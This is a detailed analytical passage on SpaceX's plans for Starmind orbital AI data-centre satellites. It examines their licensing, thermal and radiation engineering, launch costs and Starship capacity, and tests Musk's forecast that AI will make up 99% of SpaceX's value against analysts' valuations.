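Musk thinks a rocket company should win in AI because he expects AI to move into space. On the ground, SpaceX is one of several companies that buy Nvidia's chips and rent them out. Its rockets give it no advantage there, but they would matter a great deal in orbit, since by Musk's count SpaceX already launches 80% to 90% of the mass that reaches orbit each year. "The only place you can really scale is space," he said in February (Ma, 2026, *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*).

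In the August talk, Musk said AI training would happen on the ground and inference in orbit. SpaceX's earlier application to regulators similarly described satellites for large-scale inference, serving billions of users, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites*.

The division makes technical sense. Training a large model requires tens of thousands of processors to exchange data constantly, which is far easier when they are in the same building. Answering a question with a finished model takes far fewer processors, and the answer is small enough to send to Earth easily. The division also restricts SpaceX little, because Musk expects training Grok to need only about 10% of the company's compute.

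### The satellite

SpaceX calls the first model of its Starmind satellites AI1. Musk told analysts in August that each would be "essentially an optimized Vera Rubin NVL72 computer" and that launches would start in 2027, according to Statementdog's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The NVL72 is a rack of 72 Nvidia processors, which SpaceX also plans to install on the ground. NVIDIA (2026) confirmed the choice on 24 August, adding that power, heat, bandwidth and reliability impose "dramatically different constraints" in orbit and that the two companies were still adapting the design.

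According to *Starmind*, SpaceX's page on the project, AI1 has a wingspan of 70 metres and supplies its computer with 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. A full rack of 72 processors would need 144 kilowatts, more than the average supply, if each drew the 2.0 kilowatts that SpaceX's recent chips draw on the ground. Musk seems to have noticed the problem, and on 16 July he raised the design to about 160 kilowatts on average and 250 at peak, with help from batteries, according to Basenor's *SpaceX Taps Nvidia Rubin GPUs for Starmind AI1 Satellite Compute* (2026). SpaceX's page still gives the lower numbers, which the calculations below use.

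SpaceX is building a factory called Gigasat in Bastrop, Texas, to make the satellites. It expects to produce and deploy thousands of them "starting as soon as late 2027". Each thousand satellites would provide 0.12 gigawatts on average, less than SpaceX added on the ground in the third quarter of 2026. A million would provide 120 gigawatts, about 70 times the capacity SpaceX had at the end of September.

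### A licence for a million satellites

Kuper reported that SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 for up to a million satellites. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites because they use radio frequencies, opened the application to comment five days later. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX calling the project a "first step" towards a civilisation that can harness the Sun's full power.

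The FCC granted the licence on 25 November. SpaceX must launch one of its million planned satellites by November 2033, a tenth of them by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). Only the first deadline is easy to meet. Going from 100,000 satellites in 2035 to 500,000 in 2038 would mean launching about 365 a day.

Those deadlines are a poor guide to how fast SpaceX will move. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, a sceptical briefing for the satellite industry, pointed out that the FCC required no bond, so SpaceX has no deposit to lose if it misses them. The FCC also said that whether orbital data centres are commercially viable was not its decision to make. The licence therefore removes a legal obstacle but gives investors no evidence of whether the plan will work.

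SpaceX still needs approval for its plan to dispose of most of the satellites. The licence covers six bands of altitude between 500 and 1,002 kilometres, but the FCC accepted the debris plan only below 600. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that four of the six bands need further approval, and Canales found that SpaceX's own layout puts nearly all the satellites in those four. Altitude matters because thin air drags a dead satellite down from 500 kilometres within years, while one at 1,000 kilometres can stay up for centuries. The FCC postponed a decision on SpaceX's request to leave some dead satellites in very high orbits or in orbit around the Sun.

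Astronomers, Amazon's satellite business and the satellite operator Viasat objected to the constellation. Canales once worked for Viasat, which may bear on his criticisms. Secure World Foundation, which works on the safe use of space, asked for a review of collision risks and of how so many satellites burning up would affect the upper atmosphere. Smith reported that the FCC considered effects on astronomy and the environment to be outside its jurisdiction. Opponents could raise these objections again in court or in Congress, but for now the objections don't prevent SpaceX from launching.

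### Steady sunlight, and heat with nowhere to go

The main attraction of orbit is sunlight. A satellite can follow the line between day and night and almost never enter the Earth's shadow. Musk says a solar panel there is five times as effective as on the ground, which is about right. Sunlight above the atmosphere provides about 1,360 watts per square metre, all day. A panel at a good desert site receives an average of perhaps 250 once nights and weather are included.

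AI1's solar array produces 210 kilowatts at 250 watts per square metre, according to Noqta (2026), so it must cover about 840 square metres. The panels need to turn only 18% of the sunlight into electricity, which ordinary silicon can do. Musk argues that panels for space can be cheaper than those for the ground because they don't need heavy glass to protect them from hail and wind.

Nearly all that electricity ends up as heat. Space is cold, but a vacuum is also what keeps coffee hot in a flask. With no air or water to carry heat away, a satellite can only radiate it as infrared light. The power that a flat panel radiates from both sides is

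P = 2 × ε × σ × A × (T⁴ − T₀⁴)

where A is the panel's area, T its surface temperature in kelvins and ε its emissivity, a measure of how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator. σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. T₀ stands for the warmth the panel picks up from the Earth.

A satellite whose computer produces 100 kilowatts of heat would need about 98 square metres of radiator. This assumes an emissivity of 0.9, a radiator at 60°C (333 kelvins), surroundings equivalent to −53°C (220 kelvins) and a panel edge-on to the Sun, so that each square metre sheds about 1,016 watts from its two faces. At 5 to 10 kilograms per square metre, including pipes and coolant, the radiator would weigh between half a tonne and a tonne.

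Temperature makes a big difference because the heat a radiator emits rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The same computer would need 195 square metres of radiator at 20°C but only 74 at 80°C. Engineers will therefore run the coolant as hot as the chips can tolerate.

An area of 98 square metres is manageable, since the solar array is several times larger. Weight is the harder problem. SpaceX gives AI1's power as 70 kilowatts per ton, so a 100-kilowatt satellite would weigh about 1.4 tonnes in total. The radiator would take a third of that at the lower weight and more than two thirds at the higher one. The rest has to cover the solar panels, frame, thrusters, lasers and computer. The ordinary version of the computer weighs well over a tonne, so the new one will have to be much lighter. Musk calls the new rack a "radical simplification" of the normal one.

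No physical law rules out Starmind. According to Ma, Deutsche Bank similarly wrote in January that the difficulties were more about engineering than physics. But the satellite may weigh twice what SpaceX hopes, in which case each launch would carry half as much compute.

### Radiation, repairs and delay

Fast particles from the Sun and deep space flip individual bits in chips, which causes errors, and wear out the circuits over the years. A satellite that passes over the poles is hit by more of them because the Earth's magnetic field gives less protection there. Shielding helps but adds weight.

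Another argument for keeping training on the ground is that it tolerates errors less well than inference does. A flipped bit during inference may spoil one answer, but the software can run the request again. In a training run that lasts months, an undetected error can spread into the model.

In November 2025 SpaceX launched a test satellite carrying an AI server for Starcloud, a start-up that wants to build its own orbital data centres. A single server can show that modern chips work in space, but not how many of thousands would still work after five years.

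SpaceX's application promised "little operating or maintenance costs", which is true partly because nobody will visit a Starmind satellite to replace failed parts. If 5% of the processors failed each year, the satellite would be missing an average of 12% of its compute over five years. On the ground, a technician would replace the broken parts within days. SpaceX can launch spares, but it has to pay for them and for launching the extra weight.

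Ageing chips would also be a problem in orbit. The owner of a data centre on the ground can replace three-year-old chips and keep the building and power supply. SpaceX would have to abandon working solar panels and radiators along with the old chips, or keep running hardware that earns less each year.

Delay is a smaller worry, because light covers 1,000 kilometres in about 3 milliseconds and even a relay halfway around the world takes less than a tenth of a second. The satellites will pass results by laser to Starlink, which already has a working network of laser links. Text needs very little capacity, but video would need much more, as would splitting one model across several satellites.

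### What a watt costs in orbit

SpaceX has to buy the chips wherever it runs them, so the comparison between orbit and the ground depends on the other costs. Cape Fear Advisors put SpaceX's cost on the ground at $22.5 to $34.5 a watt. If the cost is $28, we can assume that $21 is for chips and computer equipment and $7 is for buildings, power and cooling. Five years of electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, with 25% added for cooling and losses, adds about $2.70, for a total of about $31 a watt.

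A satellite needs the same $21 of computer equipment per watt. Suppose the panels, radiators, lasers and frame cost another $5 per watt, or $600,000 for a satellite that averages 120 kilowatts. The $5 figure is a guess that favors SpaceX.

The next expense is launch. SpaceX has advertised a Falcon 9 flight at about $70 million for roughly 17 tonnes, or about $4,000 a kilogram. Its own cost is lower because the price includes a profit. Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, told analysts that Starship should carry four times as much as Falcon 9 and reduce launch costs tenfold. The price would fall to about $400 a kilogram if he meant the cost per kilogram, or about $100 if he meant the cost of a whole flight. Starcloud has used an even lower price of $30, although its chief executive cited $500 in March, according to Canales.

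The table gives the cost per watt at three of these prices. The third column uses SpaceX's claimed weight of 14 kilograms per kilowatt, and the last column uses twice that weight.

| Launch price per kilogram | Launch cost per watt at SpaceX's weight | Total per watt at SpaceX's weight | Total per watt at twice the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $57 | $83 | $140 |
| $400 | $6 | $32 | $37 |
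| $100 | $1 | $27 | $29 |
| On the ground | none | $31 | $31 |

At Falcon launch prices, computing in orbit costs almost three times as much as on the ground. At $400 a kilogram, the two cost about the same if SpaceX meets its target for satellite weight, and orbit costs about a fifth more if the satellite weighs twice the target. At $100 a kilogram, orbit is cheaper, but losing 12% of the processors would erase the saving by raising the cost from $27 to about $31 per working watt.

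Musk said in February that space would be the cheapest place for AI within 30 to 36 months, between August 2028 and February 2029, and would then "get ridiculously better". Space could become the cheapest place by then if Starship succeeds quickly. It is hard to see how it would get much better after that unless chips become much cheaper, because most of the money goes on chips and even free launches would save SpaceX only about a sixth of the cost.

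Independent estimates are less favourable. In the four cost models that Canales reviewed, computing in orbit costs about 50% more than on the ground at best, and over three times as much at worst. He concluded that launch capacity, cooling and chip lifespan would support "a pilot fleet at most". The gap between those models and SpaceX's hopes probably comes mainly from launch prices and satellite weight, and SpaceX has not yet shown it can meet its targets for either.

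Supporters of computing in orbit have a stronger case on speed than on cost. Google pays SpaceX about $50 a watt each year for chips on the ground. At a launch price of $400 a kilogram, sending up a watt of compute costs about as much as six weeks of that rent. If a ground site would have to wait a year for a grid connection, a company that could put its chips in orbit in two months would gain far more than it spent on the launch. SpaceX makes this argument too, calling satellites "the fastest way to scale" as electricity becomes harder to find.

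The argument for orbit holds only while power is scarcer than chips. In August Musk said memory chips were the industry's main constraint, and a satellite needs as much memory as a rack in Memphis. SpaceX also builds unusually quickly on the ground, where Musk told analysts it was planning a total of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027. It therefore has less reason to want orbit than a rival that can't get permits.

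Rivals could buy the launches and computers they need to compete in orbit. Smith counted nine companies with plans for orbital data centres, five of them American, and Google hopes to launch a prototype in 2027. NVIDIA is offering orbital versions of its computers to others as well. Musk told analysts that SpaceX charges competitors the same price to launch satellites as it charges everyone else. If that continues, SpaceX's advantage in orbit will be the difference between the price it charges for a launch and its own cost. That difference could still be large, because the rest of the world launches only about 300 tonnes a year.

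### Starship and the million tonnes

Falcon rockets cannot launch Starmind on a useful scale. Musk estimates that they carry roughly 2,500 tonnes to orbit a year in total. If SpaceX used all of that capacity for AI satellites, leaving none for Starlink or customers' payloads, it would put up about 0.18 gigawatts a year. He expects Starship to carry "well over a million tons" a year and perhaps 10 million eventually. One million tons would be about 400 times Falcon's total. To reach that in five years, SpaceX would have to more than triple its tonnage every year.

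Starship made real progress in 2026 but is still a test vehicle. It has two stages, a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage that SpaceX calls the ship. SpaceX wants to catch both with the launch tower's arms and fly them again soon after. By August, SpaceX had flown the third version, V3, twice. Musk said the second V3 flight, Flight 13, had demonstrated what an orbital mission would need.

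Starship had reached orbit twice by 1 December, according to Canales. The first time was almost certainly Flight 14, on which SpaceX had planned to deliver V3 Starlink satellites to their working orbit for the first time. Starlink customers pay for these satellites' capacity, so this would be the first Starship flight to help earn revenue, although SpaceX books no launch revenue for carrying its own hardware.

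Flight 15 followed on 13 November. The ship circled the Earth 14 times, and SpaceX caught it at the tower the next day after 22.5 hours in flight, its first catch of a ship, as Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) reported. Jewett (2026), in *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time*, called the catch a major milestone. SpaceX gave up trying to catch the booster and sent it towards the Gulf of Mexico, where it exploded before splashdown, according to EconoTimes' *Starship Flight 15 Catches Ship as Super Heavy Explodes Before Splashdown* (2026).

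SpaceX had caught boosters on earlier flights, so the loss was more a setback than a sign that the method fails. Catching the ship mattered more for Starmind, because the ship has to survive re-entry from orbital speed, and launch costs cannot fall far if SpaceX discards a ship on every flight. But a tenfold saving requires flying the same ship many times with little work between flights, and SpaceX had not yet sent a recovered ship back to orbit.

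Regulatory approval also limits launches. Canales counted about 145 Starship launches a year that US authorities have approved or cleared, across three sites. At 100 tonnes each, they would carry 14,500 tonnes a year, almost six times Falcon's yearly total but less than 2% of a million tonnes. If they all carried AI satellites of the claimed weight, SpaceX could add about one gigawatt a year in orbit. At Musk's $30 to $50 a watt, each year's launches would add $30 billion to $50 billion of annual revenue, a small part of the about $900 billion that SpaceX would need from AI in 2030 to meet its revenue target.

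SpaceX will also want many of those flights for Starlink. In August Musk hoped to be flying Starship once a day within a year, which would be more than twice the number of launches cleared. Johnsen said SpaceX was building factories and launch sites for thousands of flights a year. SpaceX can probably get more launches approved as it proves the rocket, though not quickly.

### More AI in orbit than on Earth

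Musk made his boldest forecast about Starmind in February, when he said that within five years SpaceX would launch more AI capacity each year "than the cumulative total on earth". He thought this would take 10,000 launches a year, or one every 53 minutes, and said that 20 to 30 Starships could manage them. Each would have to fly roughly once a day. Musk compared this with airlines, which operate more than 100,000 flights a day, though Starships, unlike airliners, have to survive re-entry.

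Even 10,000 launches a year might not be enough. At 100 tonnes each, they would carry a million tonnes, or about 70 gigawatts of compute at SpaceX's claimed weight. SpaceX aims to have at least 13 gigawatts on the ground by the end of 2027, and it would need 20 to 40 gigawatts in 2030 to meet its revenue target. If its competitors together have several times as much by early 2031, 70 gigawatts a year will fall short of the total on Earth. For the forecast to come true, SpaceX would have to do extraordinarily well in orbit while everyone, including SpaceX, builds rather slowly on the ground.

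SpaceX was more careful in the prospectus for its share listing. It set a goal of 100 gigawatts of orbital compute a year and said this "will require thousands of launches per year". At the claimed weight, a year's worth of hardware would come to about 1.4 million tonnes, or about 14,000 flights carrying 100 tonnes each.

SpaceX also warns in the prospectus that its estimates of future markets "may prove to be inaccurate" and tells investors not to give them undue weight. The warning covers its estimate of an eventual $28.5 trillion market, nearly $23 trillion of it in AI, as reported in *SpaceX could make $500 billion in 2028, Elon Musk says*. SpaceX's listed outside sources for its market data include an article on data centres in space by Philip Johnston, the chief executive of Starcloud. He may well be right about them, but he has a commercial interest in the idea.

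The FCC requires SpaceX to report twice a year how many Starmind satellites it has deployed and removed, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026). These reports will give anyone following the forecast official numbers.

### Terafab and factories on the moon

Starmind would run short of chips even if Starship flew every hour. Adding 100 gigawatts a year would take 60 million processors, at 72 processors per 120 kilowatts. SpaceX plans to install about 2.4 million on the ground in 2027, and those already take a large share of Nvidia's output. No supplier could increase production 25-fold in a few years for one customer.

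That is the purpose of Terafab, the huge chip complex in Texas that SpaceX plans with Tesla, Musk's car company. It would make advanced chips for satellites and many other uses. SpaceX's page on Starmind describes the satellites as open to any company's chips. That seems inconsistent with Musk's promise to build only with Nvidia, but it would allow a later switch to Terafab's own chips.

Advanced chip factories are among the hardest things to build, and neither company has run one. A delay of a year or two past the planned 2028 start would be normal and would leave SpaceX dependent on Nvidia for most of the time before August 2031.

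Later still, Musk wants factories on the moon to build the satellites and mass drivers to launch them. A mass driver is a long track that accelerates a load with electromagnets until it flies off into space. It could work on the moon because there is no air to slow the load and gravity is weak. Leaving the moon takes a speed of about 2.4 kilometres a second, compared with 11.2 for the Earth, so launching a kilogram takes about 0.8 kilowatt-hours before losses, or a few cents' worth of electricity.

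To benefit from cheap launches from the moon, SpaceX would first have to land factories and power plants there and learn to make solar panels and radiators from lunar rock. It would presumably keep bringing the chips from Earth for a long time.

Musk's share grant depends partly on data centres beyond the Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year. At AI1's claimed weight, the hardware for that much compute would weigh about 1.4 billion tonnes. Musk hopes Starship will eventually carry 10 million tonnes a year, which would provide only 0.7 terawatts.

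## What AI at 99% of SpaceX's value would require

For AI to make up 99% of SpaceX's value, it would have to be worth 99 times as much as the rest of the company. If the rest were worth $500 billion, AI would have to be worth $49.5 trillion, for a total of $50 trillion.

For AI to make up a share s of SpaceX's value, it must be worth N × s / (1 − s), where N is the value of everything else. The multiple of N is 4 at 80%, 9 at 90%, 19 at 95%, 49 at 98% and 99 at 99%. If N stays the same, going from 98% to 99% takes another 50N of AI value, slightly more than the 49N needed to reach 98%.

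The table gives the value AI would need, in trillions of dollars. Most published estimates of N are between about $0.5 trillion and $1.7 trillion.

| N | AI at 80% | AI at 90% | AI at 95% | AI at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 24.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 49.5 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 19.0 | 99.0 |
| 1.5 | 6.0 | 13.5 | 28.5 | 148.5 |
| 1.7 | 6.8 | 15.3 | 32.3 | 168.3 |

The next table starts from some known market values. The last column shows the largest N could be if SpaceX were worth the amount in the second column and AI made up 99% of it.

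| Comparison | Market value | Date | Highest possible N |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | about $2.2 trillion | 13 October 2026 | $22 billion |
| SpaceX on its second day of trading | over $2.5 trillion | 15 June 2026 | $25 billion |
| Nvidia, the first company to reach this value | $5 trillion | October 2025 | $50 billion |
| Top threshold in Musk's share grant | about $6.6 trillion | March 2026 | $66 billion |
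| US stock market | $62 trillion | End of 2024 | $620 billion |
| World stock markets | $127 trillion | End of 2024 | $1.27 trillion |

The October value is a share price of $163.42 multiplied by about 13.6 billion shares, including those SpaceX issued to buy Cursor. The June value comes from The Straits Times' *SpaceX surges 20% in first full day of trading* (2026), which ranked SpaceX among the world's six largest companies. SpaceX passed Amazon a day later, according to Global News' *SpaceX rockets past Amazon to become world’s 5th most valuable company* (2026). The stock market totals are from SIFMA, an American securities industry group, and both markets have risen since.

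If AI made up 99% of SpaceX's October value, Starlink and the rockets would be worth only $22 billion. They bring in about $28 billion in revenue a year, and Connectivity alone earns about $9.5 billion in annual operating income. Little more than two years' profit is too low a price for a growing business. Unless Starlink collapses, Musk's forecast therefore requires SpaceX to become far more valuable, so the "astronomical number" he mentioned is essential to it. To reach $50 trillion by August 2031, SpaceX's value would have to grow by about 90% a year.

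### Valuing a business that has no price

The AI segment has no market price of its own, so its share of SpaceX's value has to be estimated with a sum-of-the-parts valuation. An analyst forecasts each segment's results, converts each forecast into a value and adds up the values. To get a value per share, the analyst then adds the company's cash, subtracts its debt and divides by the number of shares.

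The quickest way to value a business from its results is to apply a multiple taken from similar companies, such as 10 times revenue or 25 times profit. Applying the same revenue multiple to the third-quarter results of all three segments would make AI 52% of SpaceX's value, but using a multiple of operating income would make it only 15%, because Connectivity earns most of the profit.

Analysts usually give each segment its own multiple, which leaves even more room for judgement. DeChesare, who writes about valuation for the website Mergers & Inquisitions, argued for separate long-term forecasts because the divisions' growth and profit margins differ so much. He also thought simple multiples tended to understate the value of Space and Starlink. If so, estimates based on multiples may overstate AI's share.

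The alternative is a discounted cash flow valuation. The analyst forecasts the cash a business will produce each year and reduces later amounts, because investors want a return for waiting and taking risks. A dollar that arrives in ten years is worth 41 cents today at a discount rate of 9.3% a year, and 32 cents at 12%.

Suppose Starlink produces $20 billion of cash next year, while AI produces none until the tenth year, when it produces $100 billion. Both amounts then grow by 3% a year. The table shows how the discount rate affects the result.

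| Discount rate | Value of Starlink | Value of AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% for both | $500 billion | $1,360 billion | 73% |
| 9.3% for both | $317 billion | $713 billion | 69% |
| 12% for both | $222 billion | $401 billion | 64% |
| 7% for Starlink, 12% for AI | $500 billion | $401 billion | 45% |

Changing the discount rate for both businesses changes their combined value by a factor of three but AI's share by only nine percentage points. AI's share falls much further if the analyst considers AI riskier and gives it a higher rate. No reasonable rate brings the share near 99%. At a 9.3% discount rate, AI would need to produce about $4.4 trillion of cash in the tenth year, instead of $100 billion, to reach 99%.

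The broker Peel Hunt has published an online model of SpaceX in which every result is zero until the user enters assumptions. Any estimate of AI's share of the company's value likewise depends heavily on the assumptions of the person making it.

### What analysts have estimated

The most detailed published valuation is also one of the lowest. Just before the listing, *One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors* (Owens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) valued SpaceX at $63 a share for the research firm Morningstar. It discounted cash flows at 9.3% and put Space and Connectivity at about $40 a share, or roughly $520 billion.

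They valued the AI business by averaging three scenarios, weighted by probability. They gave a 43% chance to orbital data centres failing, which would make the business worth minus $82 billion because of the money SpaceX had spent. They gave a 50% chance to modest success in orbit, which would make it worth $284 billion. They gave a 7% chance to SpaceX running a fifth of the world's AI computing (excluding Russia and China) from orbit by 2040, which would make it worth $1.37 trillion. The weighted average is $203 billion, about a quarter of SpaceX's value. Even in the best scenario, AI makes up only about 72% of the combined value of the three segments.

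Those forecasts already look too low for the near term. The best scenario put AI revenue at $24.2 billion in 2027, but SpaceX's AI revenue was already running at about $30 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Morningstar's *SpaceX Earnings* kept the estimate at $62 a share after the second-quarter results. In October, Owens (2026) raised it in *SpaceX Earnings* because of AI's growth but still considered the stock "significantly overvalued". A week later, Owens wrote that questions remained about how long the data-centre revenue would last.

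PitchBook, which Morningstar owns, reached a very different answer within days of the June valuation. Granda (2026), in *SpaceX Update*, valued launch and Starlink together at about $1.5 trillion and called the other $1 trillion, or 40% of SpaceX's value at the time, an "AI premium".

Granda also valued SpaceX in eight ways by adding up the values of its parts, applying other companies' revenue multiples to its expected 2026 revenue. AI's share of the total, including X, ranged from 20% to 71%. The median AI infrastructure company was worth 11.4 times its revenue, which would make SpaceX's AI infrastructure worth $187 billion. Adjusting the multiple for SpaceX's faster growth raised that to $1.18 trillion, or about 73 times revenue.

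The lowest AI shares in those calculations come more from high valuations of satellite companies than from doubts about AI. The multiple for Starlink's peers was 4.1 at the median and 138 at the 90th percentile. At a multiple of 138, Starlink would be worth $2 trillion, more than almost any estimate of AI's value.

Morgan Stanley is much more optimistic about SpaceX. On 13 October it kept a target price of $300 a share, according to FintecDaily's *大摩研报解读* (2026). The target consists of $165 for AI services to businesses, $8 for X and Grok together, $118 for Connectivity and $8 for Space. SpaceX counts the first two as AI, so AI makes up 58% of the target, and N is about $1.7 trillion. Morgan Stanley was one of the banks that managed SpaceX's share sale.

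| Estimate | Date | Method | Value of SpaceX | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of the xAI merger | February 2026 | Negotiated exchange of shares | $1.25 trillion | 20% |
| Owens and colleagues | 8 June 2026 | Discounted cash flow | $0.83 trillion | 26% |
| Granda, plain multiples | 17 June 2026 | Multiples of revenue | $0.29 trillion to $4.14 trillion | 20% to 67% |
| Granda, adjusted for growth | 17 June 2026 | Multiples of revenue and growth | $1.67 trillion to $4.86 trillion | 56% to 71% |
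| Morgan Stanley, cited by FintecDaily | 13 October 2026 | Sum of the parts | $4.1 trillion | 58% |

Other well-known valuations give only a total. Aswath Damodaran, a valuation expert at New York University, put SpaceX's shares at $1.3 trillion in June, according to the blog post *Is SpaceX Overvalued at $161?* (2026). Keith Snyder of CFRA Research recommended selling and set a target of $115 a share. AI's implied share of Damodaran's total depends heavily on what the rest of SpaceX is worth. AI makes up more than half of the total using Morningstar's estimate of $520 billion for the rest, but its implied value is negative using PitchBook's $1.5 trillion.

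All these estimates are of SpaceX's value today, whereas Musk was forecasting 2031. AI's share could rise a great deal by then if SpaceX meets its targets. But valuations already include expected growth, so for AI's share to approach 99%, AI would have to do much better relative to Starlink than these analysts expect.

Morgan Stanley has also reportedly forecast that SpaceX's revenue will reach $3.4 trillion by 2040, nine years after Musk's deadline. For AI to supply 99% of that, everything else could bring in no more than $34 billion, barely above the current rate.

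### What the share price implies

Morgan Stanley argued in October that investors were paying almost nothing for SpaceX's AI services to businesses, and some analysts held a similar view in August. They reach this conclusion by estimating what SpaceX's other businesses are worth and subtracting that from the share price.

That conclusion fits August better than October on Morgan Stanley's figures, which value Connectivity and Space at a combined $126 a share. SpaceX's shares stood at $125.33 on 4 August, which would have left nothing for AI. By 13 October they were at $163.42, leaving about $37 a share for AI, or roughly $500 billion, which is 23% of the price.

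Subtracting Morningstar's June estimates of $40 a share for Space and Connectivity and $6 for cash (after debt) from the August price leaves $79 a share for AI, or 63% of the price. Depending on the estimates used, the same share price can therefore imply that investors value AI at nothing or at nearly two thirds of the company.

The price is more informative about SpaceX's chance of reaching $50 trillion. An investor who was sure SpaceX would be worth that much in August 2031 and wanted a return of 9.3% a year would pay about $32 trillion for it now, ignoring any new shares. SpaceX's October value was about 7% of that. If SpaceX were worthless in every other case, its price would imply about a 7% chance of reaching $50 trillion. The implied chance is much lower, because SpaceX would still have Starlink and its data centres if it fell short.

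Even committed supporters tend to expect smaller valuations. Heffernan, who thinks the prospectus underestimates SpaceX's markets, set a target of $10 trillion at least ten years from now. If AI were 99% of that, everything else would be worth $100 billion, less than a fifth of Morningstar's June estimate.

### How much compute 99% would take

Morgan Stanley's report also estimates how much value additional compute would add to SpaceX. It assumes that each additional gigawatt earns $50 a watt a year, that 70% of this revenue becomes operating profit, and that investors pay 10 times that profit. A gigawatt would then bring in $50 billion of revenue and $35 billion of profit a year, and add $350 billion to SpaceX's value.

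At that rate, the 10 gigawatts of compute targeted for 2027 would be worth $3.5 trillion. AI would then make up about 87% of SpaceX's value if the rest of the company stayed at $500 billion, or 67% if the rest stayed at $1.7 trillion.

At a valuation of 10 times profit, SpaceX would need about 141 gigawatts of compute for its AI business to be worth $49.5 trillion. That is more than 80 times what it had at the end of September, and that much compute would cost $3.2 trillion to $4.9 trillion at current prices. A multiple of 10 is low for a fast-growing business, and at 30 times profit SpaceX would need only 47 gigawatts. But investors would have to keep paying that multiple for a business whose chips need replacing every few years.

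The result also depends heavily on rent. If rent fell to $30 a watt and costs stayed the same, profit per gigawatt would drop from $35 billion to $15 billion. Ten gigawatts would then be worth $1.5 trillion at the bank's multiple, and AI's share would be 75% with the lower value for N and 47% with the higher one.

### Musk's own forecast for Starlink

If SpaceX met Musk's 2030 revenue target of $1 trillion while Connectivity and Space stayed at about $28 billion a year, AI would supply 97% of revenue. For AI to make up 99% of SpaceX's value, a dollar of AI revenue would then have to be worth nearly three times as much as a dollar of other revenue. At present, AI earns far less profit per dollar of revenue than Connectivity does.

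But Musk expects Starlink to grow, and he told analysts its revenue could increase tenfold despite much lower data prices. Connectivity would then take in about $170 billion a year. If SpaceX's total revenue were $1 trillion, AI's share would be about 82%. For AI to make up 99% of SpaceX's value, a dollar of AI revenue would have to be worth 21 times as much as a dollar of other revenue.

If Starlink had $170 billion of revenue and kept its current profit margin, it would earn about $77 billion a year. At 20 times that profit, it would be worth $1.5 trillion, so AI would need to be worth about $150 trillion to make up 99% of SpaceX's value. That is more than the combined value of all the world's listed companies at the end of 2024. Lower data prices might reduce Starlink's margin, but even with a 25% margin, AI would need to be worth about $84 trillion.

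Starlink may take longer than five years to grow that much, and Musk said only that it would take less than ten. A delay would help the 99% forecast less than it seems to, because investors pay for growth in advance. If Starlink is clearly on course in 2031 to reach $170 billion of revenue, its value will already reflect much of that growth.

99% would also be very hard to reach under less ambitious forecasts. In Morningstar's middle scenario, Space and Connectivity earn about $61 billion of operating income on about $103 billion of revenue in 2035. At 20 times that income, they would be worth about $1.2 trillion, and AI would have to be worth about $121 trillion to make up 99% of SpaceX's value.

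For AI to make up 99% of SpaceX's value, it would have to be worth another $99 billion for every $1 billion added to Starlink's value. According to Statementdog, SpaceX hopes its mobile service can challenge the three largest US operators. Owens and colleagues listed one of them, Verizon, at about $190 billion in June. If Starlink's mobile service became as valuable as Verizon, AI would have to be worth about $19 trillion more.

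Musk may simply have meant that AI would be nearly all of SpaceX's value. If the company had $1 trillion of revenue and were valued at 10 times that, it would be worth $10 trillion. AI would make up 95% of that if the rest of the company were still worth $500 billion, and 85% if the rest were worth $1.5 trillion. Many people would say either result showed Musk was right about the direction, but Starlink and the rockets would make up 5% to 15% of the value rather than the 1% he forecast.

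### The $28.5 trillion market

In its prospectus, SpaceX put its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion, which is almost as large as the whole US economy was last year. An addressable market is the revenue that all sellers together could earn, usually in a year, if they reached every customer a company hopes to serve. AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of SpaceX's total, including nearly $23 trillion for business applications. Connectivity accounts for $1.6 trillion and space for about $0.37 trillion.

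AI makes up about 93% of that market. If SpaceX won the same share of sales in AI as in its other markets, AI would supply about 93% of its revenue. To reach 99%, SpaceX's share of the AI market would have to be more than seven times its share of the others. For example, with 1% of the other markets, it would take in about $20 billion a year from them and would need about $2 trillion a year from AI.

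The estimate at least explains why SpaceX spends so much on AI. If $26.5 trillion is even roughly right, a small share of the AI market would be worth more than complete success in launch. The $1 trillion revenue target also looks modest, at 3.5% of the total.

But an estimate of the market's size doesn't show what share SpaceX will win, or when. It also leaves out costs. If competition pushes prices down to the cost of computing, AI developers could sell trillions of dollars' worth of services and make little profit.

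No software market today is close to $26.5 trillion, so most of the figure must represent work that people now do. The revenue from that work could shrink as AI takes it over. If a company pays $5,000 a year for AI to do a job that used to cost $100,000, the seller's revenue from that job is $5,000. Cheaper services might attract many more customers, but nobody knows how many.

Since SpaceX based its market estimates partly on "management's estimates and beliefs", the $28.5 trillion is best read as a description of its ambitions.

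### Reaching 99% by moving the boundary

SpaceX could get closer to 99% by counting more of its business as AI. Musk told analysts in August that robots and AI would greatly increase demand for Starlink, because a computer can send billions of bits a second all day while a person averages less than one bit a second. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, also expected robots to raise demand. If most of Starlink's traffic eventually comes from machines, someone could argue that most of Starlink's value comes from AI.

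Counting Starlink as an AI business because it carries AI traffic would stretch the term. An electricity company does not become an AI business because data centres buy its power. The case is stronger when Starlink carries results from SpaceX's own AI satellites, since customers would be paying for the AI and the network would be part of the cost of providing it.

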